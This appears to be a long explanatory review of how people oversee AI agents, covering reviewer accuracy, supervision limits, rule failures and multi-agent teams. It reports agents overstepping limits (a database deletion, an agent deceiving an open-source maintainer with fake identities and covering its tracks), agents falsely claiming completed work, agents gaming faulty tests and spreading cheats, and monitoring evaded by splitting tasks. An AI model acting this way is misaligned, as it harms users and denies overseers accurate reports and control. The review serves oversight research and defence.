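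False alarms are easy to count because someone reviews each alert, but misses are hard to count because nobody reviews the runs that raised no alert. In this example, 20 harmful runs are among the nearly 99,000 that raised no alert. For a 95% chance of finding even one, an auditor would have to read almost 15,000 of them. Staging known cases takes much less work. If the company stages 100 harmful runs in a test environment and the alert flags 80, the true detection rate for cases of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. But staged cases include only kinds of harm that somebody has thought of, so it is a good idea to review a small random sample as well.

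Two agents with similar average accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, while the other needed 29.6%. The second system's errors were probably easier to pick out for review. Deployers choosing between agents should therefore consider how well they can predict each agent's failures as well as how often it fails.

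### How well do people find the errors?

An alert only brings a run to someone's attention. Gaube and colleagues identify three further ways monitoring can fail: the relevant cue may be missing from what the overseer sees, she may not notice it, or she may misread it. User studies in 2026 found all of these problems.

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, people asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only half of those participants noticed, and they still didn't get the right answer.

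The second study tested three ways of summarising an agent's record: a flowchart of the process, a written justification with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the justification and 65% with the list. The ranking is tentative, since each display had different tasks and only about two dozen such judgements. Participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did worst because many accepted a wrong answer when the process looked reasonable. A list of assumptions gives people something specific to dispute. In the billing example, "assumed that rounding caused the double charge" would be much more useful than a diagram of 60 steps.

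In the third study, a redesigned display built around requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster. As noted above, it also raised their confidence more than their accuracy, and the extra confidence appeared when they missed an error.

Reviewing finished code was hard too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

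The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on one that involved billing. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience of using agents made no measurable difference. Many participants ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

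These tasks are short and artificial, a weakness Dhanorkar and colleagues see in much oversight research. A developer who knows the invoicing code may do better than a volunteer, but in real work she will face much longer records, and most of what she reviews will be fine.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics has a simple formula for the number of machines one operator can handle, known as fan-out:

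number of agents = (time an agent can work unattended ÷ time each check takes) + 1

If a coding agent can work unattended for 20 minutes and each check takes five minutes, one developer can oversee 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents. While one agent works, the developer has time to check the other four before the first is due again.

This is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that all the agents are alike, that their checks never coincide, that she can switch between them instantly and that she does nothing else. If she needs three minutes to remember what each agent was doing, a check takes eight minutes and the limit falls to three. If the working and checking times vary at random (following exponential distributions) around the same averages of 20 and five minutes, the five agents form queues, and each waits about six minutes on average before each check. During that wait, an agent either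 sits idle or works unchecked for longer than she intended.

The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the checks. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. If careful checking takes ten minutes instead of five, the developer can supervise three agents rather than five.

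How long a software agent can work unattended is partly the deployer's choice. A robot that gets stuck often shows it, but a software agent that has misdiagnosed a problem keeps producing sensible-looking edits, so the deployer has to decide how much unchecked work it is willing to lose or repair. An agent confined to a private copy of the code might safely run all night, while the same agent with access to the live database might need a check every few minutes. Tighter permissions can therefore let one person supervise more agents.

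Longer runs won't necessarily raise the limit, because they also take longer to review. If checking always takes a quarter as long as the run, the limit stays at five whether the agent works for 20 minutes or two hours. It rises only if each hour of the agent's work takes less time to review. In practice, many deployers keep runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

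### Attention and skill

Monitoring can weaken the abilities it depends on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, an operator's skill and awareness decline as the automated system becomes more capable, so the operator is least prepared when most needed. They use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to describe the same problem with AI agents.

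Attention can fade within a session because little happens that requires a decision, and skill fades over months. A developer who no longer writes invoicing code will gradually forget why it works as it does, and she needs that knowledge to see that rounding can't explain a double charge. Newcomers may never acquire it. IMDA points out that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks from which staff used to learn, so a company may be unable to do the work by hand when its agents fail.

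Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't report observing it. Tired reviewers approve fluent summaries that are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the next model may produce more such summaries, making careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a changing plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how large the loss is. Their evidence includes research on other kinds of automation, people's own reports, and studies of tasks such as essay writing. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who often delegated work to agents caught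 about as many defects as those who rarely did. This doesn't support the idea that practice with agents makes people either better or worse overseers, though a study of 36 people at one point in time could easily miss either effect. The difference between beginners and advanced programmers is stronger evidence that losing domain skill would matter.

Some of their remedies aim to keep the reviewer thinking during a session. She might write down her own diagnosis before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "What assumption does my approval rest on?" Long jobs can be split into shifts. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI to preserve their skill. They would also separate the overseer's role from that of anyone who gains from approval, which addresses the problem of motives that Sterz and colleagues raise.

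These measures take time. If the developer spends one day in ten fixing billing code by hand, the company loses some of the savings it hoped for. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may also dislike systems that make them think harder. These measures are easiest to justify where a company depends on a few people to recognise serious errors.

### Measuring the overseers

Reviewers can be confident and wrong, so a company has to test their performance instead of asking them about it. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It also recommends looking into reviewers whose patterns differ sharply from the rest.

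Override rates and response times are both ambiguous. A low override rate, as with Claude Code's 97% approval rate, doesn't by itself show carelessness, and quick responses may come from familiarity. Response time is more useful for ruling out careful review than for confirming it. Someone who approves a 7,230-word log in 40 seconds hasn't read it, but someone who takes half an hour may have been away from the screen. Counting clicks and keystrokes doesn't remove the ambiguity. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking.

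Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest watching for changes. It is a bad sign if review times fall while approval rates stay the same, if complicated runs get no more time than simple ones, or if a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

Planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, are the most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch errors. A company needs many of them, because a reviewer who catches seven out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. A handful of tests may reveal a problem across a team but can't fairly rank its members. The planted errors must also be harmless if a reviewer approves them.

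Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

Any of these measures can become unreliable once it is a target. Reviewers who are rewarded for overrides will make needless rejections, and those rewarded for long reviews will leave windows open when they aren't reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or retraining. If most of the team misses the same error, the company should first check whether the record they were reading showed it.

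## When does approving a plan, a rule or a result fail to prevent harm?

Even a reviewer who pays full attention can approve a plan, a rule or a result and still not prevent harm, because the harm may arise at a point that her approval doesn't cover. Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure, according to where the connection between a person's wishes and the agent's behaviour breaks. Suppose the billing developer doesn't want the agent to touch the live customer database:

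- **Specification failure:** she forgets to mention the database, or forbids changes to it but not copying customers' records out of it.
- **Translation failure:** she writes the rule, but the system can't apply it, perhaps because the only available password gives full access.
- **Compliance failure:** the rule reaches the agent, and the agent runs the script anyway.
- **Inspection failure:** the trace shows that the script ran, but nobody compares the trace with the rule.

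Harm can also occur without any of these failures, when a reasonable rule works as intended and something unforeseeable happens. It helps to distinguish the types of failure because they need different remedies and different people may be accountable for them. For example, reading traces more carefully won't stop an agent whose password gives it access to everything, and rewording a rule won't help if the agent ignores it. Most real incidents involve more than one type.

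### Rules that leave something out

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set too few limits in one of its tests. AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the models' full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations.

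In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

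AISI hadn't told the agents to use the internet only for downloads, or to leave real people alone. It explains that it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The model also mattered, with unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of the 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

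A missing instruction may not be the whole explanation. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within its intended scope, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But in other runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

AISI is now building finer network controls into these simulated networks, as it had already done for its other tests. These controls also need to be specified carefully. A list of permitted sites might well include GitHub, where the agent made its malicious proposal, because many tools are available there. The controls would then have to allow downloads from GitHub but block posts to it.

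A common remedy for specification failures is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. Any list will have gaps, but somebody will complain when a missing permission blocks a step, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until it leads to harm.

This works less well for instructions about method. Writing everything down defeats the purpose of delegating, and researchers in the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed also worried that a very detailed prompt might contribute so much to a result that success no longer showed what the agent could do. People who delegate will therefore leave some instructions out, and someone has to catch these omissions later.

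### Harm in the sum of the steps

A rule that limits each action can fail to limit their combined effect. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent make any payment under $500 without asking. The rule would allow forty payments of $450, which total $18,000. The agent could do this without trying to get around the limit, for example by repeating an order each time the supplier's website fails to confirm it.

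The company can also cap the total. With a limit of $2,000 a day, the fifth $450 payment in a day would need a person's approval. But four payments a day would still add up to $18,000 over ten days, so the company also needs a monthly cap. The software has to count payments across all runs. If each run starts counting from zero, ten runs of four payments each can spend $18,000 in one day.

Money is easy to add up, but to detect other harms, a reviewer has to know what to count. The research-group leader's agent, for example, cut students off from supervision through refusals that were each defensible. Suppose it handles 100 requests, 20 of them from students, and refuses 15 of the students' requests and 10 of the others. The overall refusal rate is an unremarkable 25%, but the rate is 75% for students and 12.5% for everyone else. The leader could read all 25 refusals one at a time, agree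 with each, and miss the problem unless she sorted them by who was asking.

The same agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents. Each has asked for it and can use it, but together the copies circulate confidential work in a way the leader would never have allowed.

Baum and colleagues suggest that patterns like these should trigger escalation. For example, the agent might have to consult the leader once it has refused meetings to three students in a week, or before it sends the same manuscript to a second outsider. She can write the manuscript rule in advance because she already knows that the work is confidential, but she may not think of the student rule until she has seen the refusals. That delay is tolerable because she can offer the students new slots the following week, whereas she can't recall a manuscript. Caps set in advance are therefore most valuable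 for harms that accumulate and can't be undone.

### Rules that the system can't enforce

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup whose software car rental companies use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database and its backups in a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, according to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

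Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it was trying to fix an unrelated problem. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make it obvious which kind to choose.

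Railway's programming interface gave PocketOS no way to enforce a rule that no agent may delete production data without approval. The interface carried out deletion requests from any person, script or agent with a suitable token. A Railway feature called Guardrails let administrators forbid certain actions to other members, but its only two policies concerned public network access. The nearest substitute was a narrower token, which would have confined the agent to one project or environment.

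Reviewing the outcome couldn't have prevented the deletion either, because the database was already gone by then. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, whereas a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway later recovered all of the customer's data. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the programming interface. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups.

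The delay makes outcome review useful again if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the company has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to undo it. Customers would complain about a missing production database well before then, but people might not notice a missing archive of old invoices until Monday. The length of the delay should therefore depend on how long people take to notice a loss, and the agent's token shouldn't let the agent end the delay early.

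Some steps can't be made reversible in this way, so the check has to come before the agent takes them. For example, if the agent publishes a customer's password, deleting the page doesn't help once someone has copied the password.

A limit can also exist only in the instructions. Anthropic reports four incidents during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A false limit may be worse than no stated limit, because an agent wrongly told that it cannot reach anything real has less reason to be careful.

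Deployers can find such gaps by trying to break their own limits before the run. From the agent's environment, they can try to open an outside website, or use the agent's token to request the deletion of a dummy volume. If either attempt succeeds, the rule against it isn't in force. They should repeat the test after changing the rules, since a translation failure can also occur when a revision doesn't reach the agent. For instance, the research-group leader may write on Monday that students come first, while an agent that loaded its instructions on Friday keeps refusing them.

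### An approved plan and a wrong command

A compliance failure may consist of one wrong argument in a command. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use of Claude Code, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The automated step check in auto mode caught the mismatch.

A person approving the plan would probably have missed the problem. The plan might have read "set up billing access", which fits both roles, and the agent would have chosen the role only after the person approved the plan.

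Someone who approves a plan knows its purpose but hasn't seen the command's argument. If they approve the command itself, they see the argument but may not know what it refers to. PocketOS's agent, for example, identified the volume by a string that began "3d2c42fb", which doesn't show whether the volume is a production database or a disposable copy.

Software can help both of them. It can look up the identifier and warn that it belongs to the production database, which a customer wrote to two minutes ago. It can also turn an approved plan into permissions, so that approving read-only billing access gives the agent a credential that grants only that access. A wrong argument then fails even if everyone overlooks it. Terminal 3's payroll credential, described earlier, works similarly.

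Permissions don't help when the wrong argument poses no security risk. One of the laboratory's tasks required an agent to mark when a fly's leg was on the ground, but only during walking periods, which were listed in a second file. The programming language Python counts from zero, whereas MATLAB counts from one. If the agent overlooks this difference when it moves data between them, every label shifts by one video frame. The plan is still correct, the code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible. A scientist could catch the mistake by adding an artificial event at a known frame and checking where its label lands.

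Anthropic's automated check also stopped two larger actions. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another session, it tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (units of software running on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic published these examples to support its product and doesn't describe the agents' full instructions, so some of them may really be specification failures, in which nobody had ruled the action out.

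An agent may also refuse a direct request for restricted information but disclose it when asked indirectly. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers tried to make agents with email accounts and other tools misbehave. One agent refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in its owner's email. When asked to forward the whole message, it sent the number along with bank and medical details.

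For compliance failures, the best remedy is enforcement that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. A filter on outgoing mail could check for the number, however the researcher worded the request. But it needs a recognisable target, so it would do little to protect a confidential idea that the agent had paraphrased.

### Reports that replace the record

Inspection often fails because the reviewer reads the agent's own summary of the run instead of the record. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually proposed resetting its whole email account. It asked for confirmation first, which is usually good practice, but it asked the researcher instead of its owner.

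Ash then reported that the secret was gone. But it had erased only its local email setup, which the owner had to reinstall. The message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. If the owner had relied on the report, he would have believed the password was safe.

Shapira and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities without trying to measure how common they were. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstate their work. They gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as a security audit, and checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had read. The jobs were feasible, and seeing even one distinctive line of a file counted as reading it. Agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete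 review or didn't disclose the gap.

Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs, while only 366 runs were complete. Even if agents claimed completeness in all 366, more than half of such claims were false. Agents that made false claims also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file.

The problem is also common in ordinary coding work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true. But in a separate set of claims that agents withdrew or corrected when challenged, 69% overstated the success of the work.

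In one of these conversations, a user's server couldn't find certain database tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist before anything needed them. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared, because each block of database instructions began with a comment, which made the agent's code discard the whole block. A reviewer who checked only that the agent had added the code would have accepted its claim.

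Software can check many reports against the record. Yang and colleagues built a detector that looks for the kinds of false claim they had found. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. A simpler method, asking an AI model to find unfaithful claims, scored about 80%. Yang and colleagues also labelled the test reports, so the detector may do less well elsewhere.

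Some claims can be checked without an AI model. Software can compare the list of files to review with the files the agent opened. For claims about the outcome, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends looking at the affected system itself. In Ash's case, that would have meant looking in the mailbox.

Sometimes nobody examines the record until another alarm goes off. The behaviour in the AISI test began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice until 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI contained the incident within about an hour. It had general security monitoring, but no real-time monitoring designed for this test. Such monitoring might have caught the behaviour days earlier.

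AISI then scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At ten minutes per transcript, reading them all would take one person more than three years of full-time work. After its own incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a search that detects just 70% of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time.

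Baum and colleagues also warn that inspection can become a formality. A company may have written rules, a review schedule and a signed form for each week that don't affect what the agent does. It should ask what its last few reviews led to. If a year of reviews hasn't changed any rules, either the rules were already exceptionally good or nobody is reading the records carefully.

### Right answers from wrong methods

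A reviewer can also check a result carefully, find it correct and still approve bad work. Passi and Singh describe a task in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average those values. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group.

That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Passi and Singh quote the verdict that the answer was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

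Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average and the third fly's figure are both 5. In the next group, the figures are 1, 2, 3, 8 and 11, so the average is still 5 but the third fly's figure is 3. An agent that reports the third fly's figure as the average passes the first check by luck and fails the second. Even in the first group, its answer doesn't show how much the flies differ, which may matter as much to a scientist as the average.

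The best remedy is to ask for evidence that the agent can't easily produce if it takes the shortcut. If the agent has to submit the average for each fly, identical rows will reveal the shortcut. The researchers could also run the analysis on artificial data in which one fly is very different from the rest. Either check takes less time than reading the full trace, but somebody has to anticipate the shortcut or at least know which intermediate results matter.

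The altered test at step 44 of the billing fix creates the same problem. A passing test is good evidence that customers no longer pay twice only if the agent hasn't changed what the test expects. The developer could keep a copy of the original tests that the agent can't edit and run them on the finished code.

### What the incidents have in common

In several of these cases, the agent had run into an obstacle. An upload failed, there was no tool for deleting email, or a cybersecurity challenge seemed to have no permitted solution. PocketOS's agent was trying to fix another problem when it deleted the database. Sakana's research system tried to extend its time limit when experiments overran. These agents tried to reach the goal in a way that the people in charge hadn't considered when they set the task.

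Plan approval is weak protection when a step fails, because people mostly approve what the agent will do if things go well. It would be useful to require the agent to ask a person before it responds to a failed step by changing where data goes, what access it uses or how many things it affects. For example, an agent that fails to save a file to an internal drive could try the drive again without asking, but would need to ask before switching to a public website.

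The alternative route was dangerous because the agent already had the access it needed. Figures on Claude Code users' broad permission rules suggest that such standing access is common. It can also become more dangerous even if the permissions don't change. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. Deployers should review an agent's permissions when they upgrade the model, even if the agent's job stays the same.

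Where the harm was limited, a check or a means of recovery usually kept the agent's action from having its full effect. In AISI's case, a maintainer had to accept the code. At Anthropic, an automated check reviewed the command, and at PocketOS, Railway could still recover the data. The maintainer's refusal shows that human review can work when the reviewer understands the project and has the power to refuse. But AISI warns that in several cases greater harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

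Zhu and Cai propose widening an agent's authority only where there is evidence that people can limit it, detect its failures and recover safely. They offer this as a guideline, not an established law. In the research they reviewed, the evidence that agents can take more kinds of action was more convincing than the evidence that people can verify those actions or recover from mistakes.

Published incidents probably overrepresent sudden failures, because people can only report the failures they notice. They notice a missing database when it stops a business, but they can miss labels that are wrong by one frame or students getting fewer meetings. Blocks and undo windows address sudden failures. To find gradual ones, someone has to keep comparing the record with what people wanted, even when nothing seems wrong.

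## What changes when agents direct other agents?

In the billing example so far, one agent has done all the work. The developer could instead give the job to a lead agent that directs other agents. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes this arrangement in Claude Code, where a lead can delegate to teammates that research, debug and build in parallel. For the billing fix, the lead might brief one helper to find the cause of the double charge, one to write the fix and one to test it. It accepts each helper's work or sends it back, then gives the developer one code change and a summary.

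When a lead agent directs helper agents, it does much of the checking that the human overseer would otherwise do. It judges the helpers' plans, answers their questions and reviews their results, while the overseer sees the lead's summary of the helpers' summaries. How useful this checking is depends partly on whether the lead makes different mistakes from the helpers.

A lead agent's review may not catch a helper's mistakes if both run the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents running the same model tend to make the same choices in similar circumstances. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Suppose the lead and a helper would each misdiagnose the billing bug 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of jobs. If they always made the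 same mistakes, both would be wrong in 10%, and the lead's review would catch none of the helper's mistakes. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends that a monitor run a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family.

### How limits get lost between agents

The developer's instructions reach a helper only if the lead passes them on, and the lead may rewrite them. Here is how four of her limits might fare:

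| What the developer wrote | What happens at the handover | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't connect to the live customer database | The lead writes "don't change the live database" | A helper copies customer records out of it |
| Prefer a small change to a rewrite | The lead leaves this out | A helper rewrites the invoicing code |
| Ask me before altering invoices that customers have received | The lead writes "ask me if anything is unclear" | A helper finds nothing unclear and alters them |
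| Never change an existing test without saying so | The helper tells the lead, which leaves it out of the summary | The developer never hears about the altered test |

Small losses add up over several handovers. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving any given instruction, there is a 60% chance that all ten of her instructions survive one handover, but only a 21% chance that they all survive three. The lead could attach her original text to every brief, which would prevent the rewording but not the omission in the last row. Blocking the database in the helpers' sandboxes would be safer still, because it doesn't depend on anyone's wording.

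A handover can also make it appear that she authorised a step when she didn't. Claude Code's automated check uses the user's messages to determine whether she authorised a step. If a check on a helper treated the lead's brief as a message from her, and the lead had written "test this on the live database", the check might allow step 41 even though only another agent had asked for it.

Information can get lost between agents too. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and together these pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In the billing team, one helper might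 notice double charges on invoices with no fractions of a cent, which rules out rounding as the cause. That won't help the team if the helper doesn't mention it, or if the others have already settled on the rounding theory.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team that Anthropic ran, with one lead and 999 helpers. In 28.7 hours, the team wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify.

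Before the run, people gave the team 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 results proved in an earlier project. They told the lead to divide up the work and the helpers to consult the lead if a task was unclear. The agents organised the rest through a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes for one another.

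Software checked the agents' work during the run. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, which is stricter than auto mode in Claude Code, where most edits in the project folder skip the classifier. A separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline, and a grader checked the proofs that agents submitted. No researcher steered the work, but the lead agent got 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.

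Approving every step would have been impractical. If each agent had taken only one step a minute, the team would have taken about 1.7 million steps, and a person spending 30 seconds on each would have needed about seven working years to review them all.

People had been somewhat more involved in August 2026, when dozens of agents took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof. Anthropic published it in September. Even then, according to Anthropic, people only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's statements.

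Delegating this much was reasonable because people kept control of what counted as success. An agent could waste hours on a useless intermediate statement, but a false proof of the final theorem still wouldn't pass. The billing developer's tests are a weaker check, because they cover only the cases somebody thought of and an agent may be able to edit them. Her agents may also be able to reach real customers' records, whereas the mathematical team's sandboxes had no internet access.

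The difficulties Martin describes are mostly practical. Early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Martin calls the 1,000-agent run a toy experiment. It reproduced a result Anthropic already had, so people knew beforehand that the statements they supplied could be proved.

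### How cheating spreads through a team

A team can also behave worse than its members do alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

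Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests it could see expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass that test. The agents had instructions not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test as faulty. A cheating agent made the test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer whenever that test's input appeared.

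In Vaid's experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their code. The record labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

That gap may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. If some problems are more tempting than others, agents working on them will see more cheats and also be more likely to cheat anyway. A more controlled experiment avoids this, because Vaid chose how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

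| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is surprisingly high for a model that rarely cheated alone. Vaid traced much of the difference to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A lead might easily write the same thing in a brief ("you're done when the tests pass") without meaning to encourage cheating.

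Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer running gpt-5.6-luna approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a model that often cheats can still be good at spotting cheating. But the cheats stayed in the record, nearly all of them labelled "rejected", and 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. The label may have had less effect on these agents than finding code that worked.

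Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. But on a second problem, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

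Warnings helped if they came early enough. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the existing cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before it is accepted. For the billing fix, a protected copy of the original tests would have to run before any helper's work counts as finished. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

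The 94% rate comes from programming problems that all had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it doesn't measure how often deployed teams cheat. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. But in other settings too, a good record in solo tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a team, so deployers should also test agents that can see one another's graded work.

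### Why checking each agent isn't enough

Suppose one billing helper finds the address of the live database, a second writes a script that uses it, and a third runs the script after being told it is "the test script". A check of only the third helper's history would miss that the script uses the live database, because the history would show only an agent running another helper's script as instructed.

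People can exploit this. Anderson describes a hacking group that got past Anthropic's monitoring by using Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and giving those tasks to other Claude agents. Anderson also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent's actions separately fails against this tactic.

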